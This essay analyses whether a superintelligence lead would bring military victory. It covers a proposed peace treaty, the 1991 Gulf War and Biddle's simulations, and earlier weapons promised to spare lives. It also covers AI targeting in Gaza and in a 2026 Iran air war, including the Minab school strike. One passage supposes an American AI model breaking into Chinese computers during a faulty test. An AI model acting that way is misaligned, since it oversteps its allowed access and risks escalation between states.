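A group of academics and peace campaigners has drafted a Universal Global Peace Treaty, under which countries would promise not to declare or fight wars with each other, including wars fought with superintelligence. They would take complaints about violations to the United Nations. The treaty would also provide for tracking deaths from armed conflict, and an optional protocol would commit members to negotiate an end to civil wars. Its supporters suggest it take effect once 40 UN members have ratified it. A separate convention on cyberweapons and AI would forbid countries from developing, producing or stockpiling AGI or superintelligence weapons.

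The treaty's supporters hope it would make countries less afraid of each other's AI projects, and so less likely to attack them. They also expect the world to condemn and resist a state that used superintelligence for conquest. As evidence that reputation matters, they cite research finding that Britain and the United States ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions partly from self-interest and partly because they wanted other countries to see them as civilised.

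More unusually, the drafters hope to influence the superintelligence itself. A machine that learned about the treaty might conclude that humanity wants peace, and resist a government's order to start a war. But a machine can know what people want without caring about it, and engineers who could make it care would already have solved much of the control problem.

The treaty would do little to stop a state determined to build military superintelligence. The UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, and states have broken that rule many times. Forty countries could bring the treaty into force without the United States or China. A government that expected a decisive advantage might also decide that it was worth the condemnation.

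*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead aims to stop countries from building superintelligence. It would preserve access to AI well short of that level, and it notes that the treaty's stability depends on checking whether every member complies. This would address the danger of a race more directly than a promise not to fight, but it would require far more intrusive inspections.

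The United States and China have agreed to much less. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round planned for November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but under Trump's naming policy "super intelligence" means AI in general. Exchanging views doesn't commit either country to restraint, but the incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding. If an American model broke into Chinese computers during a faulty test, Washington could explain what happened before Beijing decided how to respond.

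## What the Gulf War of 1991 shows about a technological lead

The case for racing, and much of the case against it, assumes that a technological lead can leave an opponent helpless. Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, which he uses to show how much of a military advantage a lead of 20 or 30 years gives.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States gathered an army in Saudi Arabia to drive the Iraqis out. The coalition started bombing on January 17, 1991, and on February 24 began a ground war that lasted about 100 hours. Marines attacked straight into Kuwait while two corps swept through the desert around the Iraqis' western flank, a move known as the left hook. Iraqi conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers. Parts of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, fought and lost nearly all their armour.

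In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner puts coalition deaths at 292 and Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000, and says the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He adds that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, that the coalition barely matched it in numbers, and that Iraq had plenty of time to prepare its defences.

### How many Iraqis fought and died

Aschenbrenner's figure for the coalition is close to other counts. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) puts the coalition's dead at 240. *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller, 1995) lists 209 killed in battle, 146 of them American, and another 108 Americans killed in accidents. Mueller estimates that Iraqi defenders directly killed at most 54 of the 146 Americans who died in battle. The others died from friendly fire, unexploded munitions and a missile that hit a barracks.

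Estimates of the Iraqi military dead vary far more, from a few thousand to 200,000. Aschenbrenner cites no source for his range, but it resembles several estimates from the early 1990s. Mueller thinks the true number was probably no more than a few thousand.

The highest estimates of Iraqi deaths came partly from subtraction. American intelligence believed that about 545,000 Iraqi troops were in and around Kuwait when the war began. The coalition took about 87,000 prisoners and perhaps 100,000 soldiers escaped, which would leave more than 350,000 unaccounted for. The coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, spoke of "a very, very large number of dead" in some Iraqi units. Mueller argues that most of the missing soldiers had never been there. Many units were far below full strength, and before the war the army had regularly sent soldiers home on leave, and many never returned. He thinks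 Iraq may have had fewer than 200,000 troops in the area when the bombing started.

He also points out that few prisoners had wounds. When the Americans held 37,000 prisoners, 800 needed medical care, a fifth of them for problems such as dehydration. If the same proportions held for all 87,000 prisoners, about 1,500 had battle wounds. Modern wars tend to produce about three wounded soldiers for each one killed, so only about 500 soldiers in the prisoners' units would have died. American troops reported burying 577 Iraqis.

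But prisoners are a poor guide to losses in the units that fought hardest, because soldiers killed in their tanks could not surrender. Mueller partly allows for this, and his total is well above 500. Nobody has a reliable count, but the shortage of bodies and wounded men makes 50,000 look too high.

The number of Iraqi troops matters more to Aschenbrenner's argument than the number of deaths. If Mueller is right, the coalition's 795,000 troops outnumbered the Iraqis by about four to one. Mueller also ranks Iraq's armed forces sixth in the world at best, and only if the count includes hundreds of thousands of reservists and recruits, many of whom never turned up. The coalition's advantage in numbers, rather than technology, would then explain some of the victory.

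### Why the coalition lost so few people

The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its rapid victory of 1967. The most accurate published forecast of its losses was three times too high, and most were wrong by more than a factor of ten. Biddle, a defence analyst, tests the usual explanations for the low losses against what happened in particular battles.

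Air power is the most popular explanation, but much of the Iraqi armour survived the bombing. Six weeks of air attacks destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks in the area, leaving around 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles. The Republican Guard lost less than 24% of its tanks. Biddle estimates that at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

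Better tanks don't explain the result either. The US Army's M1A1 had a powerful gun and thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through dust. The Marines mainly used 1960s tanks with neither, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they also met Iraqi armoured units that fought back. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lose mock battles to a highly skilled opposing force with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks that the Republican Guard used.

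The left hook can't be the main cause, because the Marines attacked prepared defences head-on, and so did the corps that met the Republican Guard. Superior numbers can't explain the results of the most important battles. At Medina Ridge, for example, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi force of roughly equal size and killed about 340 Iraqis in 40 minutes with no American casualties.

Mueller's explanation is that the Iraqis had terrible leaders and little wish to fight. They left their western flank open even though *Newsweek* had printed a map of the likely attack around it. Biddle agrees that the Iraqis fought badly, but argues that the Republican Guard did fight, and that incompetence alone can't explain the coalition's record-low loss rate. Israel in 1967 and Britain against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 also had much better soldiers than their enemies, yet their loss rates were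 at least ten times as high.

The two disagree less than they seem to, because Mueller's evidence of low morale comes largely from the conscripts and Biddle's evidence of resistance from the Guard. Biddle concludes that new technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects, and that neither alone would have kept losses so low.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's best-documented case is the Battle of 73 Easting. Three American cavalry companies ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm on the afternoon of February 26. One company, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

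The Iraqis shot back and counterattacked after dark, so they had not given up. But they had made serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, and the sand couldn't stop a shell and showed the Americans where to aim. Their lookouts gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, many crews were staying out of their vehicles, and some mistook the first explosions for another air attack and ran to the shelters. The Americans destroyed dozens of vehicles before the crews could get back to them.

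These mistakes made the American technology much more effective. Thermal sights were deadly because the Iraqi tanks sat above ground. The bombing affected this battle most by keeping crews away from tanks that had survived it. An attacker on foot with light machine guns could have done far less with the same opportunities.

American skill mattered too. The companies kept a tight formation through the sandstorm, and 85% of their regiment's shots hit their targets.

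### Refighting the battle on a computer

Biddle tested his explanation with results from Janus, a US Army computer simulation. Analysts simulated 73 Easting several times, varying the Iraqi mistakes, the American technology and the skill of the American advance. When they changed nothing, the Americans lost 2 vehicles and the Iraqis lost 86.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
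|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
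| Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a straggling advance | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Despite their technology, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles against a defence that made no mistakes, and destroyed only about 30 Iraqi ones. The tanks stayed hidden below ground until the Americans came close enough for the Iraqi crews to see them, so the long range of the American thermal sights was useless.

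Correcting only one mistake did the Iraqis almost no good. Digging in properly raised American losses by three vehicles if the Iraqis had no warning, and by about 48 if they did. Technology also mattered, since the Americans lost 40 vehicles without thermal sights or air supremacy, even when the Iraqis made both mistakes.

The simulation covers a single battle, and a defence without mistakes would require troops as good as the Americans, using Iraqi equipment. Few armies are that good. Biddle's theory therefore predicts that an army with a technological lead will defeat many opponents with light losses but suffer heavy losses against the best ones. He describes new technology as a wedge that drives skilled and unskilled armies further apart but does not greatly change wars between equally skilled ones.

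### Biddle's critics

Four analysts criticised the theory in 1997. According to *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), the political scientist Daryl Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, and that either its technology or its skill alone would have been enough. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment had beaten back an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. The fighting at Wadi Al Batin suggested that technology was enough too, because Iraqi shells had struck M1A1 tanks at close range without penetrating their armour.

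Biddle answers that Burqan was mainly a defensive battle, and defenders have often won such battles with few losses. At Wadi Al Batin, the Iraqis were as unskilled as elsewhere. At least 76 T-72s scored 4 to 11 hits in total at point-blank range, but they still destroyed four M1A1s, whose armour is thinner at the sides and rear.

He also objects that Press explains why the war was so one-sided, which is easier than explaining why coalition losses were the lowest on record. But the easier question may matter more in the debate about superintelligence, because a state can defeat its rival without record-low losses. Biddle also writes that the coalition's victory was no surprise. His evidence therefore counts mostly against Aschenbrenner's promise of winning "without taking significant casualties", and less against the claim that a large lead wins wars.

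The other three critics, Thomas Mahnken, Barry Watts and Thomas Keaney, gave air power more credit and blamed the bombing for much of the Iraqis' poor performance. Biddle replies that Iraqi troops had fought hardly any better against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. Bombing also can't explain why Iraqi engineers didn't know how to dig in a tank. He answers the complaint that he relied on a simulation of one short battle by saying that the simulation fills about 8 of his article's 40 pages. Press, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, later agreed with him about the bombing, calling air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for Iraq's defeat.

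In his 1997 reply, Biddle goes further and doubts that the coalition needed a technological lead. He suspects the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it no more skillfully. On this view, weapons on both sides had become so deadly that mistakes led to heavy losses, and the Iraqis made far more mistakes. If he is right, the result Aschenbrenner attributes to a lead in technology owed at least as much to a lead in skill.

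### The revolution in military affairs after 2001

Many American officials took the war as proof of a "revolution in military affairs", in which precision strikes and better information would replace large ground battles. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* reports that Admiral Bill Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the new technology made American victory "inevitable". Air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened this belief, and the Pentagon made it official policy in 2001.

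The invasions that followed seemed to prove the officials right. In Afghanistan in 2001, small teams of special forces and CIA officers called in air strikes to support local fighters, and the Taliban government soon collapsed. In Iraq in 2003, a larger force quickly defeated the Iraqi army, with only about one American casualty for every 2,500 personnel. But insurgents fought the Americans for years in both countries. Malkasian writes that these wars "removed all momentum" from the revolution in military affairs. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended production of the F-22, the world's most advanced fighter aircraft, and spent money on trucks that could survive roadside bombs.

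The insurgents avoided the kind of battle that American technology was built to win. The historian Lawrence Freedman had warned in 1998 that weaker opponents would play for time, inflict pain and try to influence American public opinion. An article in War on the Rocks argues that success in 1991 made the United States overconfident and encouraged it to neglect irregular warfare and governance.

Even the Gulf War achieved only part of what American leaders hoped for. The coalition's superior weapons drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait but did not remove Saddam Hussein from power. He then crushed two uprisings, apparently killing tens of thousands of people, by Mueller's account.

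The American lead also shrank. Malkasian describes how Russia and China studied the war and built air defences and long-range missiles to counter American air power. By the mid-2010s, American planners no longer expected to control the skies as they had in 1991. But China may have missed part of the lesson. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) notes that a Chinese military encyclopaedia drew conclusions about air attacks, electronic warfare and logistics but left out the coalition's superior training.

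The strategist Colin Gray had predicted in 1996 that the advantage would be temporary. *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* (Wirtz, 2025) reviews his reasons. Enemies prepare for whatever worked last time. Rivals copy new technology, and can do so especially fast when it comes from commercial companies. An army that depends on information is vulnerable to losing it. Wirtz thinks Gray was largely right, and sees drones as the latest stage of the same process. In Ukraine, ten drones costing $500 each can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank.

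Gray's point about copying applies to AI, which also comes from commercial companies. But Russia and China took about two decades to catch up with the air power of 1991. If superintelligence gave its owner a similar advantage, and the owner used it within a year or two, rivals might not have time to copy the technology.

### Weisiger on the limits of perfect intelligence

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the lessons of past wars to AI that can decide better and faster than people. He expects such AI to bring real military advantages but not easy victories over a competent opponent.

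One reason comes from game theory. Suppose a defender can block only one of two mountain passes, and the attacker has to choose a pass without knowing which one is blocked. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, the attacker will run into the defences half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose fairly often against an unpredictable enemy.

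An intelligent planner can choose the best available gamble and still lose. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The main German force advanced through the Ardennes while the Allies were sending troops into the Low Countries. If the Allies had realised sooner where the main attack was coming, they might have cut off and surrounded the German force.

Opponents can also spread out, hide, dig in and give up territory to gain time. An AI might find the easiest route through their defences, but Weisiger writes that it would "still be far from free". He adds that hackers have no reliable way into computers cut off from outside networks. Stuxnet did reach such computers in Iran, but only after years of preparation.

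Opponents also adapt to new weapons. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jammers and simple nets. Weisiger expects the enemy to concentrate on whatever machines gave an AI-led army its advantage, so the army would have to keep replacing them, and its factories' output would limit how hard it could fight. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would remove much of this limit, but only for a state that already had them.

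Weisiger's best-supported argument is about politics. Like Mateusz, he notes that the United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan despite its military power. He thinks AI could even make occupation harder, because people who suspected that every friendly message was machine-made propaganda might resist more stubbornly.

### Whether superintelligence could create the skill gap

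The best reply to Weisiger draws on Biddle's own findings. If advanced weapons are devastating in skilled hands against an enemy who makes mistakes, a superintelligent commander could both supply the skill and cause the mistakes. Bombing did something similar in 1991 when it drove Iraqi crews out of their tanks. In the simulations, removing the lookouts' warning cut American losses from almost 50 vehicles to 5, even though the Iraqi tanks were properly dug in. Biddle points out that an army can guard against the loss of its lookouts by treating their silence as an alarm, but a superintelligence might imitate their voices on the radio and report that all was well.

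Unpredictability also protects a defender only while its choice stays secret. If the attacker has a sensor that can detect which mountain pass is blocked, choosing the pass by coin toss no longer helps the defender.

And the lead could be much larger than in 1991. Biddle accepts that "gross inferiority" in technology would be disabling, and that future weapons might make his conclusions out of date. A well-dug-in tank was hard to destroy in 1991 because thermal sights couldn't detect it through soil and shells couldn't get through enough soil to reach it. Thousands of small drones searching every hole might find it anyway. Biddle also found that the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can survive, so if the lead were large enough, even the most careful human army might make too many.

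This reply is convincing for a lead equal to a century of ordinary progress, but much less so for a lead of a year or two, because new designs take time to become weapons. A rival that close behind would also have its own AI, which wouldn't need to be superintelligent to remind lookouts to report, check that tanks were below ground or coordinate artillery. The Iraqis' worst mistakes were simple, so weaker AI might be enough to prevent them.

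Mock battles could test part of this without a war. At the National Training Center, an army could put an AI in command of the visiting unit, with its usual equipment, against the skilled opposing force that almost always wins. If the AI's side won with very few simulated casualties, and kept doing so after its opponents had spent months adapting, that would be strong evidence that AI can create a skill gap. If its advantage disappeared after a few rounds, Weisiger's argument would look stronger. Repeating the battles with better and worse equipment would help separate the value of the AI's decisions from the value of its weapons.

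Armies could also test whether new sensors find well-hidden troops when the operators don't know where to look. If the sensors regularly found them, that would undermine the claim that a prepared defence always inflicts losses on the attacker.

The most informative real war would be one between two well-trained armies, one of which had much better AI. Observers would learn little from an easy victory over a badly trained army, because Biddle's theory predicts that too. To judge whether AI helps a state achieve its political aims, they would have to follow the defeated country for years after the fighting, because a war can look like a success at first, as the invasion of Iraq did in April 2003.

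## Whether weapons meant to spare lives have done so

People made promises about earlier weapons much like those now made about superintelligence. Richard Gatling thought a rapid-fire gun would shrink armies, Giulio Douhet thought bombing cities would end wars quickly, and American and Israeli officials have said that guided weapons and AI let them bomb with little harm to civilians. The lesson of these cases depends partly on motive. If people sincerely tried to save lives and failed, good intentions are not enough. If they wanted a deadlier weapon and called it humane afterwards, there is reason to distrust such promises, but less evidence of what a real attempt would achieve.

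### Gatling's gun and smaller armies

Gatling, an American inventor of farm machinery, patented his hand-cranked gun in 1862, during the Civil War. In an 1877 letter he recalled watching soldiers leave Indianapolis for the front and seeing the wounded, sick and dead come back. Most of the dead had died of disease. He reasoned that if a gun let one man do "as much battle duty as a hundred", countries would need much smaller armies, and fewer men would face battle and sickness.

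He was right about disease, which killed about two-thirds of the soldiers who died in that war. His argument is weaker where it assumes that the gun would lead to smaller armies. A state with 100,000 riflemen could replace them with 1,000 gunners and keep the same firepower, but it could also keep all 100,000 men and add the guns. A state with the small army would lose to a neighbour with the large one, so once both could buy the gun, neither could safely shrink its army. In the First World War the two sides mobilised more than 60 million men.

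For a while, machine guns did let small armies beat larger ones. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim guns, the automatic successors to Gatling's, killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men, though artillery and rifles also did much of the killing. When both sides had machine guns, attackers died in huge numbers. More than 19,000 British soldiers died on July 1, 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, many of them under machine-gun fire. Artillery killed more soldiers than machine guns did over the whole war, but the machine gun didn't prevent those deaths. Disease did become less deadly to armies, but mainly because of vaccines and better sanitation.

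Gatling's letter is weak evidence of his original motive, because he wrote it about 15 years later, when he was selling guns to armies around the world. In 1864 he had recommended the gun to President Lincoln as a way to crush the rebellion. Saving lives may well have been one of his aims, but his customers wanted firepower, and they decided how many soldiers to keep. A superintelligence that could do the work of a hundred staff officers, or control machines that replaced a hundred infantrymen, would leave its owner with the same choice.

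### Douhet and the bombing of cities

Douhet, an Italian general, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921, with the trenches of the First World War fresh in his mind. Bombers could fly over trenches, and he thought nothing could stop them. He expected them to attack cities with explosives, fire and poison gas. Civilians, who he believed could bear less than soldiers, would then make their government give up, perhaps before its army had finished mobilising. He thought such wars might prove "more humane" than earlier ones because they would be so short that fewer people would die in all.

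He was open that the bombs would kill civilians. The Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* quotes his claim that aircraft could ravage an enemy's "whole country by chemical and bacteriological warfare", and calls his plan a terror campaign. Others also expected bombing to work through fear. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of Britain's Royal Air Force, put the psychological effect of bombing at 20 times the physical effect, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. American officers preferred to bomb selected factories, because they believed a modern economy is so interconnected that it collapses if a few key parts fail.

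The Second World War tested both ideas. The British and American air forces dropped 2.7 million tons of bombs in the campaign against Germany, lost 79,265 airmen, and killed several hundred thousand German civilians. The official American survey found that German morale fell sharply, but that this did not make the government collapse or surrender. German arms production kept rising into 1944. *Regime Change from the Sky* (Smith 2026) points out that British cities had already endured heavy bombing without giving in. The war in Europe lasted nearly six years, longer than the First World War, whose trenches had horrified Douhet.

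American raids on Schweinfurt, the town that made most of Germany's ball bearings, counted against the theory about key factories. The raids did heavy damage, but the Germans had stockpiles, bought bearings abroad and redesigned machines to need fewer of them. The theory about civilians was flawed because people who had lost their homes depended more than ever on the government for food and shelter, and in a dictatorship they had no safe way to demand peace.

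The political scientist Robert Pape later studied more than 30 bombing campaigns. Just Security summarises his four ways of using bombs to make an enemy give in: punishing civilians, threatening worse to come, killing leaders, and making the enemy's military plans unworkable. The last has by far the best record, but Douhet was relying on punishing civilians.

Bombing can shorten a war without winning it alone, so the Stimson Center applies too strict a test when it counts the bombing of Germany as a complete failure because Allied soldiers still had to land in Normandy. Later attacks on oil and transport hurt Germany's war economy and may have saved some lives by shortening the war. But they worked by leaving tanks without fuel, not by the mechanism Douhet had described. His admirers could also object that nobody dropped gas on Europe's cities, so nobody tried his full plan. The atomic bombing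 of Japan came closest to the sudden blow he imagined, but Japan was also facing a blockade and a Soviet attack when it surrendered.

Douhet's main aim was to win wars from the air, but saving lives was part of his argument from the start. Britain turned to bombing whole cities for the more practical reason that its bombers could not reliably hit anything smaller. An official study in 1941 found that of the British bombers credited with attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it.

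### Guided weapons and AI targeting in Gaza

Guided bombs cut the number of bombs needed to hit a small target from thousands to about one. This offered a way to spare civilians by avoiding them rather than frightening them into surrender. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) describes the wide appeal after 1991 of the promise of "quicker victories, fewer fires, and fewer casualties". Guided weapons made up 8% of the munitions American forces used in the Gulf War, 29% of those NATO used in Kosovo in 1999 and 68% of those used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

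Barrett-Taylor and Wilde distinguish precision from accuracy with the example of a watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow. Similarly, a bomb can land within a few metres of the chosen point and destroy the wrong house. American precision strikes in Iraq failed to kill the senior leaders they targeted and killed more than 100 bystanders.

In Vietnam, American commanders wanted guided bombs to destroy well-defended bridges without losing aircraft on repeated missions. Protecting civilians was not the main reason armed forces first wanted these weapons, but it later became a more formal aim. Congress created a Pentagon office in 2022 to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Schwartz in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

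Israel's army used AI to help choose targets in Gaza. A system called the Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, and another, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants. Lavender's database reportedly held about 37,000 potential targets (Moffett, 2026, *Faster, not wiser*). In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's choices were mistakes. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly.

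The officers also said that the army had permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. They said it used unguided bombs on junior militants to save its more expensive bombs. The army denied that Lavender produced a list of approved targets and described it as a database that analysts used to cross-check intelligence.

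Sparing lives was one of the army's stated aims. An Israeli official said in 2023 that the Gospel let the army do great damage to Hamas with minimal harm to civilians. But the clearest change was in the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until January 2023, said that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and that AI could produce 100 a day. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians.

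AI alone doesn't explain that number, because commanders chose how many civilian deaths to accept. The same software with a limit of zero would have led to a very different campaign. But Kochavi's figures suggest how a more precise system can still kill more civilians. Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. If AI halved the deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by 50%.

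### The 2026 air war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Officials described the bombing campaign as the "most precise" in history, a description Arquilla disputes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. The White House said every target was a legitimate military target. The war is the fullest recent test of AI-supported bombing, because the attackers used AI to choose targets on a large scale and quickly gained almost complete control of the air.

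According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's Maven system combined intelligence from many sources and suggested which unit should attack each target, from which direction and with which weapon. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners could click, drag and drop their way through work that used to take hours or days.

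Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude helped intelligence officers identify places of interest but did not create targets directly.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and averaged around 500 a day over the opening weeks. Arquilla calculates that 500 a day allows just under three minutes for each target. The Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour would allow less than four seconds each.

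This arithmetic exaggerates the rush because it assumes that one person checks every target in turn. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, they would have had nearly two and a half hours for each target. Better evidence of hurrying comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation and reported in September 2026 that vetting that once took hours had shrunk to minutes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly anti-administration account, relays these findings.

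### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arquilla puts the dead at 150, including 120 children, and Bloomberg at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults among the dead. More than four months after the attack, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

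The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a separate Just Security analysis noted that only the United States was known to be using them in this war. They seem to have hit precisely where they were aimed. The school should never have been on the target list, but American records still showed it as part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door.

There had been several chances to correct the mistake. A wall separated the school from the base by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The Washington Post (2026) found that new entrances appeared around the same time, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

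Military databases also contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen's sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the software for developing targets.

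Officials have disagreed about AI's part in the disaster. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that investigators counted overreliance on AI among the causes. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory information, but it did not flag the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

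These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Nobody has shown that AI mistook a school for a naval base. People supplied the old information, and some of them trusted software to catch errors they no longer had time to look for. Arquilla's phrase "a terrible man-machine failure" is therefore fairer than blaming either alone. But most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials who may want to protect themselves, and the Pentagon had not released its report by late September. Moffett reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to check the target.

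The strike on the school in Minab can't by itself show how precise the whole campaign was. Arquilla counts nearly two dozen other schools and ten hospitals that air strikes hit in the following weeks, which makes it harder to treat Minab as an isolated accident. A full test of the claim that AI saved lives would require the total number of soldiers and civilians killed in the war, including those in countries where Iran retaliated, and an estimate of how many people would have died without AI.

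According to ProPublica, a former special operations targeter named Bryant was a senior adviser in an ambitious Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm about a year before the war, and believed the military was finally taking the problem seriously. Hegseth then cut the staff doing this work by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon's tools for finding and hitting targets had improved while its effort to protect civilians shrank, so sparing lives was at best a minor aim by the time the war began.

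### Military success without a political result

Analysts who doubt the purpose of the war in Iran still credit the air campaign with success. Just Security calls it tactically impressive. The United States could strike almost anywhere in the country with little risk, and it destroyed missile launchers, ships, air defences and command centres. Smith argues that air power can work well when the aim is modest, such as setting back a missile or nuclear programme for a few years. In 1972, American bombing helped stop a North Vietnamese offensive, although it didn't change who won the war.

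American and Israeli leaders had also hinted at regime change, which the campaign failed to achieve. An air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first night, but his son Mojtaba, who is considered at least as hardline, succeeded him. During the war, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. Two truces brought pauses but no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Holland and Alashray reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026) that Trump had declared one of them over in July. On August 19, Iran was rejecting another ceasefire and keeping the strait shut, according to Hilotin's *Iran rejects new ceasefire, demands permanent end to conflict*.

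One of the main ways superior technology was supposed to save lives was by winning wars quickly. In January 2020 the retired Air Force general David Deptula argued that a war with Iran could be "sharp & short" if the United States used cyberattacks and its most modern aircraft but no ground troops. The Stimson Center observes that the war was neither sharp nor short after a month of bombing.

Better aim could not have fixed the main problems. Just Security argues that killing Khamenei at the start used up America's greatest threat before any bargaining began, and convinced Iran's rulers that they were fighting for survival. Closing the strait also took little military power. Shipowners stay away if they think an attack is likely, so Iran needed only enough mines, small boats and mobile missiles to keep them afraid. Smith notes that air power had done more in Afghanistan in 2001 and Libya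 in 2011 because local fighters took advantage of it. Iran had no organised opposition ready to do the same.

### Arquilla's case against faith in bombing

Arquilla's *In Iran, air power fails America once again* describes the war as the latest attempt to make an old theory of air power work. Arquilla suggests that Trump and the Pentagon's leaders may have believed technologists who said AI would finally let bombing do what the American airman Billy Mitchell had promised in the 1920s. In Arquilla's view, AI mostly made the attacks faster. The Pentagon judged progress by the rate of attack and the share of listed targets hit, while the enemy scattered and disguised what it most needed to keep.

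The goal of 1,000 targets an hour and the decision to ignore warnings for the sake of expediency both support this reading. So does the hope, which generals and other officials have expressed to Arquilla, that AI will make strategic bombing effective. Strategic bombing here means attacking a country's leaders, industry and infrastructure rather than supporting troops in battle.

He objects to that use of AI, not to military AI in general. He praises Ukraine's drones, in which AI can take over the final approach if Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. They have helped slow the Russian advance to fewer metres a day than the British managed at the Somme. He also thinks AI is good at managing supplies and predicting when aircraft will need repairs.

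Arquilla's history is less one-sided than his conclusion, since he admits that 78 days of bombing in 1999 contributed to Serbia's decision to withdraw from Kosovo. Just Security also warns against crediting or blaming air power alone when a government is using a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy as well, as the United States was in Iran. Arquilla doesn't separate failing to win from failing to spare civilians, though bombing can kill few civilians and still achieve nothing politically, or win a war while killing many. Iran's refusal to give in is strong evidence against the promise of quick victory, but it doesn't show how carefully the attackers chose their targets.

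### Whether a superintelligence would have spared the school

Someone who wants to build superintelligence can accept every fact about Minab and argue that the case supports building it. The data were out of date and the people were rushed. A superintelligence would not have been tired or short of staff, and it could have compared old and new satellite images, found the school's website, read the analyst's note, and done the same for the other thousand targets before the first launch. The argument is convincing for mistakes caused by outdated data and rushed work.

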